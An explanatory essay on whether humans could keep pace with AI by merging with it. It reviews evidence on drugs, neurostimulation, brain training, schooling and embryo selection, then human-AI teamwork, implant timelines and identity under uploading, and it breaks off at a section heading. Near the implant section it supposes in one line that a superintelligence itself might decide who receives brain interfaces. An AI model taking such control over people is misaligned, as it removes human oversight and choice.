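Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Trials of drugs and training seldom use a full IQ test. They usually report a standardised mean difference, the gap between the treated and untreated groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. *Amfetamine and methylphenidate medications for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 or more a large one. On an IQ test, an effect of 0.2 would equal 3 points and move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

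People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence. Practice can raise a score on one test without changing general intelligence. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student to repeat strings of digits after hearing them once. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat nearly 80 digits, up from 7. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

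### Stimulant drugs

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline from the gaps between neurons, so these chemical signals last longer. Doctors prescribe it for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. They prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, modafinil raises levels of the same two chemicals in the cortex and indirectly affects several others.

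*Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an early meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many trials, in which methylphenidate improved memory by 1.4 standard deviations. An effect of that size on an IQ test would be 21 points, but *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that the same analysis found no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's behaviour. In a larger set of meta-analyses of healthy adults, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) put the overall effect at 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil. Those effects would equal about 3 and 2 IQ points if they carried over to an IQ test, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

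Most of these trials used short, simple tasks. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to everyday planning. They gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on different occasions, and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit.

On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but their searches were more random and they packed less valuable loads. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Luck alone would narrow the gap between the two groups from one session to the next, but would not reverse it.

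The drugs may mainly make people want to work. Methylphenidate increases people's interest in monotonous tasks such as arithmetic exercises, according to *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on memory, creativity or executive function across many measures, although the volunteers believed the drug had improved their performance. Someone who is tired or bored could still benefit, since keeping at a dull job for another two hours is often more useful than a slightly better memory. But stimulants can disturb sleep, and amphetamine and methylphenidate carry a risk of abuse. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than exercise, computer training or sleep.

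### Stimulation from outside the skull

A magnetic stimulator is a coil that a researcher holds against the head. Its rapidly changing magnetic field creates an electric current in the cortex underneath, strong enough to make neurons fire. Electrical stimulators send a current of one or two milliamps between pads on the scalp. This current is too weak to make a resting neuron fire, but it can make neurons slightly more or less likely to fire.

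In 2015 Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions of direct-current stimulation in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Repeated sessions combined with practice look more promising. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 72 people had five days of mathematics training. Some received random noise stimulation, a rapidly fluctuating current, over the front of the brain. Others received it over the parietal cortex, further back, or had a sham treatment.

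People whose frontal and parietal regions were already strongly connected learned calculation better. Frontal stimulation mainly helped those with weaker connections, who would otherwise have tended to learn less. Stimulation could become a useful aid for people who struggle with arithmetic. But each group had only about two dozen people, and the experiment tested newly taught calculations, a much narrower skill than general intelligence. The results also give little reason to expect much benefit for people who already learn easily.

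Magnetic stimulation has produced a similar result for memory. Wang and colleagues (2014) stimulated a parietal area with strong links to the hippocampus in 16 healthy adults for five days, and they became better at remembering which word went with which face. No trial has shown a lasting rise in IQ from either kind of stimulation.

### Brain training

The commercial promise of brain training depends on far transfer, which is improvement in tasks unlike the one people practised. Near transfer, improvement in similar tasks, is easier to achieve. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* reports that meta-analyses have found near transfer from training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. The hope was that a better working memory would also improve reasoning, because almost all reasoning uses it.

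Careful tests have not supported the hope that chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory training make children more intelligent. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of all three and found small to moderate benefits on average, but better studies found smaller ones. Many weak studies compared trained children with children who did nothing special, so the trained children may have done better because someone gave them attention and told them to expect progress. When the comparison group also had an engaging activity, most of the advantage disappeared. Chess masters tend to be more intelligent than average, but probably because intelligent people are more likely to become good at chess.

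Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report that brain training has zero overall effect on far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those trained. They also find little or no variation in results between programmes beyond what chance would produce. Defenders of brain training argue that averages hide programmes that work, but if that were so, results would vary more. A new programme could still succeed, but two decades of trials have not indicated which one might.

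### School

Unlike brain training, schooling raises IQ scores, if not necessarily intelligence itself. It is hard to show that school causes the difference, because cleverer children also stay in school longer. Norway provided a natural experiment between 1955 and 1972, when its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling, based on later tests of more than 100,000 military conscripts.

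A meta-analysis of 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants found gains of about 1 to 5 points a year. Its estimates depend on the stage of schooling, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports:

| Extra schooling | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| One more year of basic education | 2.06 |
| One more year of higher education | 1.20 |

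The figure for higher education is the least secure. No natural experiment supports it, so researchers compare people who had similar IQ scores before university. But a single test measures ability imperfectly, and of two people with the same early score, the one who goes on to university was probably already slightly more able. Some of the apparent gain therefore existed before university.

*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants linked to staying in school as a substitute for random assignment. It estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling, which supports the middle of the range. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children and found gains in working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge.

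It is less clear that school raises general intelligence. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed about a thousand Scots who took tests at 11 and again at around 70. The results were most consistent with schooling improving several specific skills rather than the general ability behind them. This may not matter for most practical purposes, since better skills are worth having. But people in rich countries spend well over a decade in education, so few more years could easily be added.

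### Choosing between embryos

Embryo selection takes place during IVF, when a clinic fertilises several eggs and usually transfers one embryo at a time. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose an embryo with a high score, without changing its DNA.

The expected gain over a random choice is

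gain = E(n) × s, where s = 15 × √(R²/2)

Here E(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The spread of predicted IQ among siblings, s, depends on R², the share of IQ differences in the population that the score accounts for. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the formula halves R² because siblings share parents, which makes the genetic variance between them half as large as in the population.

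If R² is 14%, then s is 15 × √0.07, or about 4 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos then gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 4, or about 6 points. The same formula roughly reproduces the main published estimates and the newest commercial one.

| Polygenic score | R² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score cited by The Infinitesimal | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Ceiling estimated from a large study of siblings | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
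| Nucleus Genomics, September 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Ceiling for common variants in *Embryo selection* | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |

Nucleus, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, advertises a larger number. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) quotes its founder's claim that the company's model can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Those 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skip the test get a random embryo, not the worst one, so the company's own white paper puts the benefit at about 7 points. With five embryos, a more typical number, the benefit is about 5 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated 2.5 points.

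Nucleus's 19% can't be compared directly with the 14% ceiling because the two figures use different scales. The company tested its score against a short reasoning quiz in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and adjusted the result for the quiz's random errors. If the quiz has a reliability of about 0.6, 19% of the differences in underlying ability is about 12% of the differences in quiz scores. The adjustment is reasonable, since an embryo's genes influence ability and not luck on one test, but it accounts for part of the improvement since 2019. Without the adjustment, the best of five embryos would gain about 4 points.

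Choosing embryos by a genetic score can raise IQ by several points on average even if the score predicts individual children's IQ very unreliably. If IQ varies about three quarters as much among siblings as in the whole population, a score as accurate as Nucleus reports would identify the more intelligent of two siblings only about 64% of the time. In September the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

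Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight, a rival company, also screens embryos for IQ and that experts are wary. Scores work less well for people without European ancestry, who are scarce in the training data. A variant that raises IQ may also have unwanted effects elsewhere in the body. According to *Foretelling the Future*, most evidence on polygenic screening comes from modelling, not from children born after screening. Comparisons of adult siblings are a good substitute for now, but they can't show how these children will turn out.

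Choosing from more embryos would increase the gain only slowly. The Infinitesimal calculates that it would take about a thousand embryos to double the gain in predicted years of schooling from choosing among ten. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that the company is interested in making eggs and sperm from other cells, which could supply more embryos. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined repeating the selection in a laboratory: choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and choose again. They estimated that ten rounds could add up to 130 IQ points. No one has completed one round with human cells, and a genetic score that predicts differences among ordinary people may fail far outside the normal range.

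Embryo selection also cannot raise the intelligence of anyone already alive. A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the Singularity. This delay weakens the hope that more intelligent people could be ready in time to make AI safe.

### Editing many genes at once

Editing embryos could in principle introduce variants that neither parent carries. *Heritable polygenic editing*, which models the effects on disease, predicts that editing many variants in human embryos will become feasible within three decades. Critics replied in *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025).

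The most advanced experiments so far have changed a few well-understood sites. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University targeted a cholesterol gene and a pair of blood genes at the same time. They used base editors, which change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the cells they examined had the intended change in both copies of the cholesterol gene. Eight of 25 embryos injected with the protein after fertilisation reached the later stages of early development, compared with none of 19 injected with the editor as RNA.

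Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different edits. Mosaicism makes the result hard to predict, and a test on a few cells can miss it. The June preprint reported no large deletions at the target sites. However, AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), an account of the version published in September, says that large deletions sometimes occurred, though much less often than with older CRISPR methods. Egli concludes that the technique is not yet safe for clinical use.

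Intelligence would be far harder to edit than cholesterol. Thousands of variants influence it, and a common one typically changes IQ by a fraction of a point. If each edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. A 1% risk of serious damage per edit would then harm more than half of the embryos. Researchers would also need to know which variants cause the differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can work well with variants that merely sit near the causal ones, but editing those nearby variants would achieve nothing.

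### Why large gains may be hard

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. A larger or busier brain would need more fuel and produce more heat. Brain size is also limited because a baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis. Extra size seems to help little, since a brain one standard deviation larger than average is associated with only about 4 extra IQ points.

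Signals also have further to travel in a bigger brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second, and many fibres within the brain are much slower, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster but take up more room, which would make the brain bigger still.

Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), argue that evolution has also balanced the mind between competing demands. Some of these trade-offs arise within a single task. Attention, for example, tends to improve as dopamine rises to a moderate level and worsen beyond it, so a drug that improves attention in a distractible person may impair it in someone already near the optimum. The reversal in the knapsack experiment fits this pattern well.

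Improving performance on one task can also worsen performance on another. For example, a memory that kept every detail would make it harder to see what many experiences have in common. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) found such a trade-off when they stimulated the brains of people learning an invented set of number symbols. Stimulating the parietal cortex made people learn the symbols faster but use them less automatically, while stimulating the front of the brain slowed their learning but made their use of the symbols more automatic.

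These arguments don't prove that people are already as intelligent as biology allows. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why humans haven't already evolved it. They describe three kinds of answer that leave room for improvement:

- Conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy could be fatal in a famine, but many people now have more food than they need, and a caesarean section can deliver a baby with a large head.
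- Evolution favours what people may not value. It rewards surviving descendants, so a talent for mathematics would spread only if it helped people to have them.
- Evolution can't reach every good design. It works by small changes, each of which has to survive, and it could never have replaced a nerve fibre with a copper wire.

An enhancement that fits none of these deserves suspicion. Stimulants for well-rested people are a doubtful case, because the body could easily have evolved to release slightly more dopamine. Better combinations of existing genetic variants look more promising, because healthy people with IQs above 145 show that the human brain can support at least that much intelligence. Hills and Hertwig's trade-offs are therefore a better argument against easy gains and gains far beyond the human range than against moderate ones.

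### A few points and a millionfold

On the more generous estimates, choosing the best of ten embryos might add 7 points to a child's IQ, two extra years of education 4 points, and a stimulant that works 3 points. The total is 14 points, nearly one standard deviation. The true total would probably be lower, because the gains may overlap and the drug's effect on IQ is a guess.

If the average IQ of a whole generation rose by just 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. A society with four times as many exceptionally able scientists might make discoveries noticeably faster.

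Comparing this with Kurzweil's millionfold expansion takes an extra assumption, because IQ ranks people and doesn't measure an amount of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70. If each standard deviation (15 points) doubled what a person's mind can accomplish, which is a generous assumption, 14 points would not quite double it. A millionfold gain would take about 20 doublings, or 300 IQ points. Even Shulman and Bostrom's 130 points, after ten rounds of a procedure that nobody has carried out, would multiply it only about 400 times. On these figures, almost all of the increase would have to come from computers outside the skull, as Kurzweil expects.

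## Could a human joined to an AI keep up with an AI alone?

If computers did almost all of a merged person's thinking, the brain would be by far the slowest part of the combination. A rival AI could use the same computers without waiting for a brain. An article on The Conversation raises this problem for Musk's plan. People might at first fill gaps in what the machine can do, but as it improves there may be less reason to include them. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) reports the essayist Gwern's prediction that any useful pairing of human and machine would last ten years at most, because the human would soon be only a liability.

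The human could make the pair slower, make its answers worse, or both. The effect on speed is easier to calculate.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to a person working with an AI:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours need a human. If an AI does the rest a hundred times faster, its part takes 0.9 hours and the whole job takes 10.9, about a ninth of the time the person would need alone. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the total to 10 hours, so the pair can never be more than ten times faster than the person alone.

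An AI that can do every step has no such limit. The table gives the speed of each as a multiple of an unaided person's speed.

| Machine's speed | Pair, 10% of the work human | Pair, 1% of the work human | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 1 million |

The pair can keep up only if the person does a smaller share of the work as the machine gets faster. Suppose a job would take a person a thousand hours, and the pair must finish it in no more than twice the time the AI would need alone. If the AI is a thousand times faster than the person, the person can do only about one hour of the work. If it is a million times faster, the person can do less than four seconds of it.

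This comparison assumes that the AI alone would do the job as well as the pair. If the person contributes something the AI lacks, the pair could still outperform the AI despite being slower, especially when the work isn't urgent.

### What happened in chess

Vinge suggested in 1993 that human-computer teams should enter chess tournaments. Five years later Garry Kasparov, who had recently lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, played Veselin Topalov with each man using a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage.

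Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments let people and computers team up in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of the computer-assisted grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. A player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games without computers. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker computer completely outclassed the only unaided machine to get through the main event. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" could beat a strong computer alone (quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*).

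The teams' advantage may have been smaller than their victories suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from these tournaments with a similar number by computers playing alone. The teams more often chose the move that a later, stronger program preferred, and they produced 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

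The advantage of human-computer chess teams over computers alone, whatever its size, didn't last. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone won a qualifying event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big* reported that by 2013 a computer alone could increasingly beat a computer with human help. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best human-computer team finished third.

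When humans and chess programs played as a team, the human's job was often to choose between programs that recommended different moves. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how software took over that job too. Researchers combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination switched approach when one got stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

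Correspondence chess is a fairer test of what people can add, because players may use any program and take days over a move. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to win by finding moves whose value programs could not detect. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with one he had prepared before the game. He thinks newer programs based on neural networks have left people very few such chances. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), his championship, which ended that year, had only one normal win in 120 games, excluding a clerical slip and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

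The large number of draws suggests that play is now so close to perfect that a person can add almost nothing. It doesn't show that people make the play worse, since a player can always copy the program's move.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated mixed chess teams to study how a team can tell which partner's move to trust. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned without seeing human games. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. When the partners were roughly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent, Leela alone scored 35%, and the pair scored up to 54%. As Leela got stronger, the gain from pairing them shrank and then vanished.

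Yet an idealised chooser that could see how each game would continue still found positions where the weaker partner's move was better. These positions were few, and a realistic chooser couldn't identify them. A person might likewise sometimes make a better choice than a far more capable machine, without anyone being able to tell when.

One reader objected to Gwern's prediction, arguing that chess is a poor guide to the rest of human life because it has limited options and no hidden information. *Cyborg periods*, a post from the ACS research group, allows for this by treating each field separately. People outperform AI in a field's "human period", teams of humans and AIs outperform either alone in its "cyborg period", and people add nothing or do harm in its "AI period". The post puts chess in the AI period, but programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period.

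### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. On average, the human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

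The results depended above all on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the teams fell 0.54 behind it. The contrast appears clearly in two experiments with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

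In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

Judging when to overrule an AI gets harder as the AI improves. When there are two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a person's doubts must be more than 2.7 times as likely to arise when it is wrong as when it is right (73 divided by 27). That threshold rises to 99 times for an AI that is right 99% of the time, and to 999 times for one that is right 99.9% of the time. A brain implant wouldn't lower the threshold, although it might conceivably help people meet it.

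Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. In creative tasks they beat the better partner by 0.19 standard deviations on average, but so few experiments tested this that the gain could be due to chance. Researchers assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance in only three experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends doing this in research, and sometimes collecting independent judgements before the partners communicate.

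Most of the AI systems in these experiments were simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, so the results may not apply to current models. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, and found much the same pattern for generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies can't show that this was the cause.

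Peer-reviewed experiments take a long time to publish, so few can have used the models of late 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, stronger models will make human-AI teams fall further behind at tasks that AI can do alone.

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that large language models made physicians more accurate but also led them to follow incorrect advice. In forecasting, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the best human's predictions about new ventures with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the result was no better than the model's predictions alone. However, the researchers combined the predictions after they were made, and people might have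 added more if they had discussed the ventures with the model.

AI research still seems to be in its cyborg period, in which researchers and AI agents together can do more than the agents alone. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks without help, though they are improving quickly.

People are also still needed where an AI can't do the whole job. Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians at a chain of Kenyan clinics made 16% fewer diagnostic errors when an AI system checked their work. The system could not have examined the patients by itself. A brain implant would add little to this human advantage, which cheap, capable robots would reduce.

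### Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills?

The more people rely on AI, the less they may be able to contribute. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with other students, those who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 got 48% higher marks during practice but 17% lower marks in a later exam without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

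Adults can also learn less when they work with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster.

There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

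Losing a skill may not matter if a machine always does the task better, and few people regret being slow at long division. The loss matters more if the person is supposed to notice the machine's mistakes, because they need their own knowledge to do so. It would also leave a merged person worse off than before the merger if the connection failed.

People can also learn from machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which chess players learned concepts that came from an AI system and were absent from human games, and could then use them unaided. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have neglected this way of improving human–AI teams. Such learning increases the person's own ability, but only as fast as a human can learn.

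### Setting the aims

Advocates of merging can answer that a person need not take part in every step. The person could choose the aims and leave the rest to the machine, as a homeowner tells an architect what kind of house to design. Amdahl's law then allows very large speedups, because the human share of the work shrinks as the job grows. Ten hours of thinking about aims is 10% of a hundred-hour job but 0.001% of a million-hour one. The discussion of *Cyborg periods* notes that people's preferences would still be valuable even if AI were better at everything else.

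If people set the aims and the AI does the thinking, merging would not let people think at the machine's level, as some hope. It would also leave little need for an implant, since people can state their aims with a keyboard.

People also cannot settle all their aims at the start. A large project keeps raising choices that nobody foresaw, and each time the machine must either wait for a person to decide or guess what that person would want. If it works a thousand times faster than a person, then during a ten-minute wait it could have done about a week of round-the-clock human work. Competitors who let their machines guess would pull ahead. If the choices also depended on reasoning that no human could follow, the person's approval might become a formality.

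### Speeding up the brain

Advocates could instead accept that the brain is slow and propose to speed it up. The small gains from drugs and training suggest that the biological brain can't be sped up much. Engineers might do better by moving some of the brain's work onto computers.

Moving only part of the brain's work onto faster hardware would help little. If a tenth of a job depended on the brain and engineers moved half of that work onto very fast chips, the pair's maximum speed would rise from ten times an unaided person's to twenty. To stay close to a machine a thousand times faster than a person, they would have to move about 99% of the brain's share. The original objection therefore stands, because the pair stays competitive only if the biological brain does almost none of the work. This leaves open whether the person would survive such a transfer.

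Even a complete and very fast emulation of a human brain might not keep up. It would still think like a human, and an AI with a better design could outperform it on the same hardware, just as a human would outthink Vinge's hypothetical dog mind running at high speed.

### Would the interface arrive in time?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The forecasting panel's median dates for AI that outperforms professionals in desk work are 2047 and 2050. Brain implants have developed slowly by comparison. Neuralink was allowed to begin its first pivotal trial 22 years after the first BrainGate patient received an implant. Cochlear implants, which restore hearing, took 23 years from the first operations in 1961 to American approval in 1984. An implant for healthy people would also have to offer enough benefit to justify surgery, and none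 has done so yet.

A successful device would then have to reach billions of people. If the number of Neuralink participants, now a little over 30, kept growing tenfold every two years, it would pass three billion around 2042. That would be extremely fast for brain surgery, but still only a few years before the panel's dates and about fifteen years after the AI Futures Project's. Today's kind of implant, which lets people move a cursor, would also be of little use. At the historical pace of progress, a device that records even a million neurons is about 60 years away.

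Implants might still arrive in time if the panel's dates are right and AI greatly speeds up the engineering. They almost certainly won't if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, unless governments or companies hold back AI development.

A superintelligence might build the interface itself. Suppose human engineers would need 16 years to research and design the device, then four more to see how it fares in human trials. Amdahl's law applies here too, because even unlimited intelligence could eliminate only the 16 years, unless it also found a way to shorten the trials, for instance with very accurate simulations of the brain. An interface therefore seems possible within several years after superintelligence arrives, even if not before.

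During those years, people would live alongside a superintelligence without being able to merge with it. They would need some other way to stay safe. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, would decide whether anyone got the interface and on what terms.

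## Would the person who merged still exist?

Competition with much faster machines pushes people to replace their brains, the kind of merger they are least certain to survive. Merging saves someone from obsolescence only if that person still exists afterwards. The procedure replaces humans if it ends one person's life and starts another being's.

Merging could end the person's existence in two ways. The resulting being might have no conscious experience, or it might be conscious but be somebody else. Even a being exactly like the original person could be a different individual. If someone murdered one of two perfectly identical twins, the victim would not live on as the other twin.

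### What does survival require?

On biological theories, a person exists as long as their body, or at least their brain, stays alive. Psychological theories require continuity of memory, belief and character, so that each day's mental life grows out of the previous day's. Other philosophers think a person's existence depends on a continuing stream of consciousness, in which each experience flows into the next. Dreamless sleep seems to break the stream, but defenders usually answer that a sleeping brain keeps its capacity for experience.

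| What has to continue | AI assistant | Brain implant | Emulated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living body or brain | Person survives | Survives while the brain still works | Dies with the brain |
| Memory and character | Survives | Survives unless the implant changes them drastically | Survives if the copy is accurate, though a second copy causes trouble |
| The stream of consciousness | Survives | Survives unless the implant interrupts it for good | Depends on whether computers can be conscious and how the transfer happens |

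The theories agree about whether a person would still exist after the kinds of merging that add least to their abilities, but not after the kinds that might add most. Even implants can complicate the question, because some patients with deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease have said they no longer feel like themselves, although nobody doubts that they are alive.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which about 34% favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds a perfect duplicate elsewhere, and 38% called this survival while 31% called it death. The 2020 survey asked about uploading, and respondents were more pessimistic, with 54% choosing death and 27% survival. A survey can't settle whether a person would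 survive uploading, but the experts' division and general pessimism are relevant to anyone considering it.

### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

In gradual uploading, tiny devices take over from neurons one at a time. Each sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain in this way every month for 100 months, until nothing biological remains. (With 86 billion neurons to replace, the devices would have to take over about 330 every second for more than eight years.)

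Chalmers considers what could happen to the man's consciousness as his neurons are replaced. It might vanish suddenly, but then a single replacement would make the difference between rich experience and none. If that step were split into smaller ones, the difference would depend on one neuron, or part of one. Consciousness might instead fade. Halfway through, the man might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the red of a sunset. He would reason as well as ever but be wildly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay throughout.

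If so, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers thinks a simulation of a conscious system would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace his brain, a patient goes blind but hears his own mouth announce that he can see a red object. Defenders of Chalmers can reply that the patient could not have such horrified thoughts unless his brain worked differently, and the chips have not changed how it works. That reply succeeds only if thoughts depend entirely on how the brain works, which Searle denied. Doctors could not settle the dispute by asking patients, because a perfectly replaced brain would produce the same answers on either view.

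Some scientific theories of consciousness also conflict with Chalmers's view. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical connections inside the hardware. It implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience, even while perfectly simulating a conscious brain. Chips wired together like neurons might have more. On this theory, if a distant data centre took over the work of a patient's neurons by radio, the patient could lose nearly all experience without showing it.

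Even if consciousness survives, the man could have become someone else, but it is hard to say when. Replacing 1% of his brain surely doesn't end him, and neither does replacing the next 1%, so he should still be there after the hundredth replacement. A critic can answer that removing one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it either, yet eventually no heap is left, so perhaps the man dies gradually. Chalmers replies that ordinary life also replaces the brain's matter over the years, so the critic's reasoning might show that everyone is slowly dying and turning into someone else. He adds that a man who stayed awake throughout would have an unbroken stream of consciousness, which he considers a very strong reason to say that the same person continues.

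### When the original is still there

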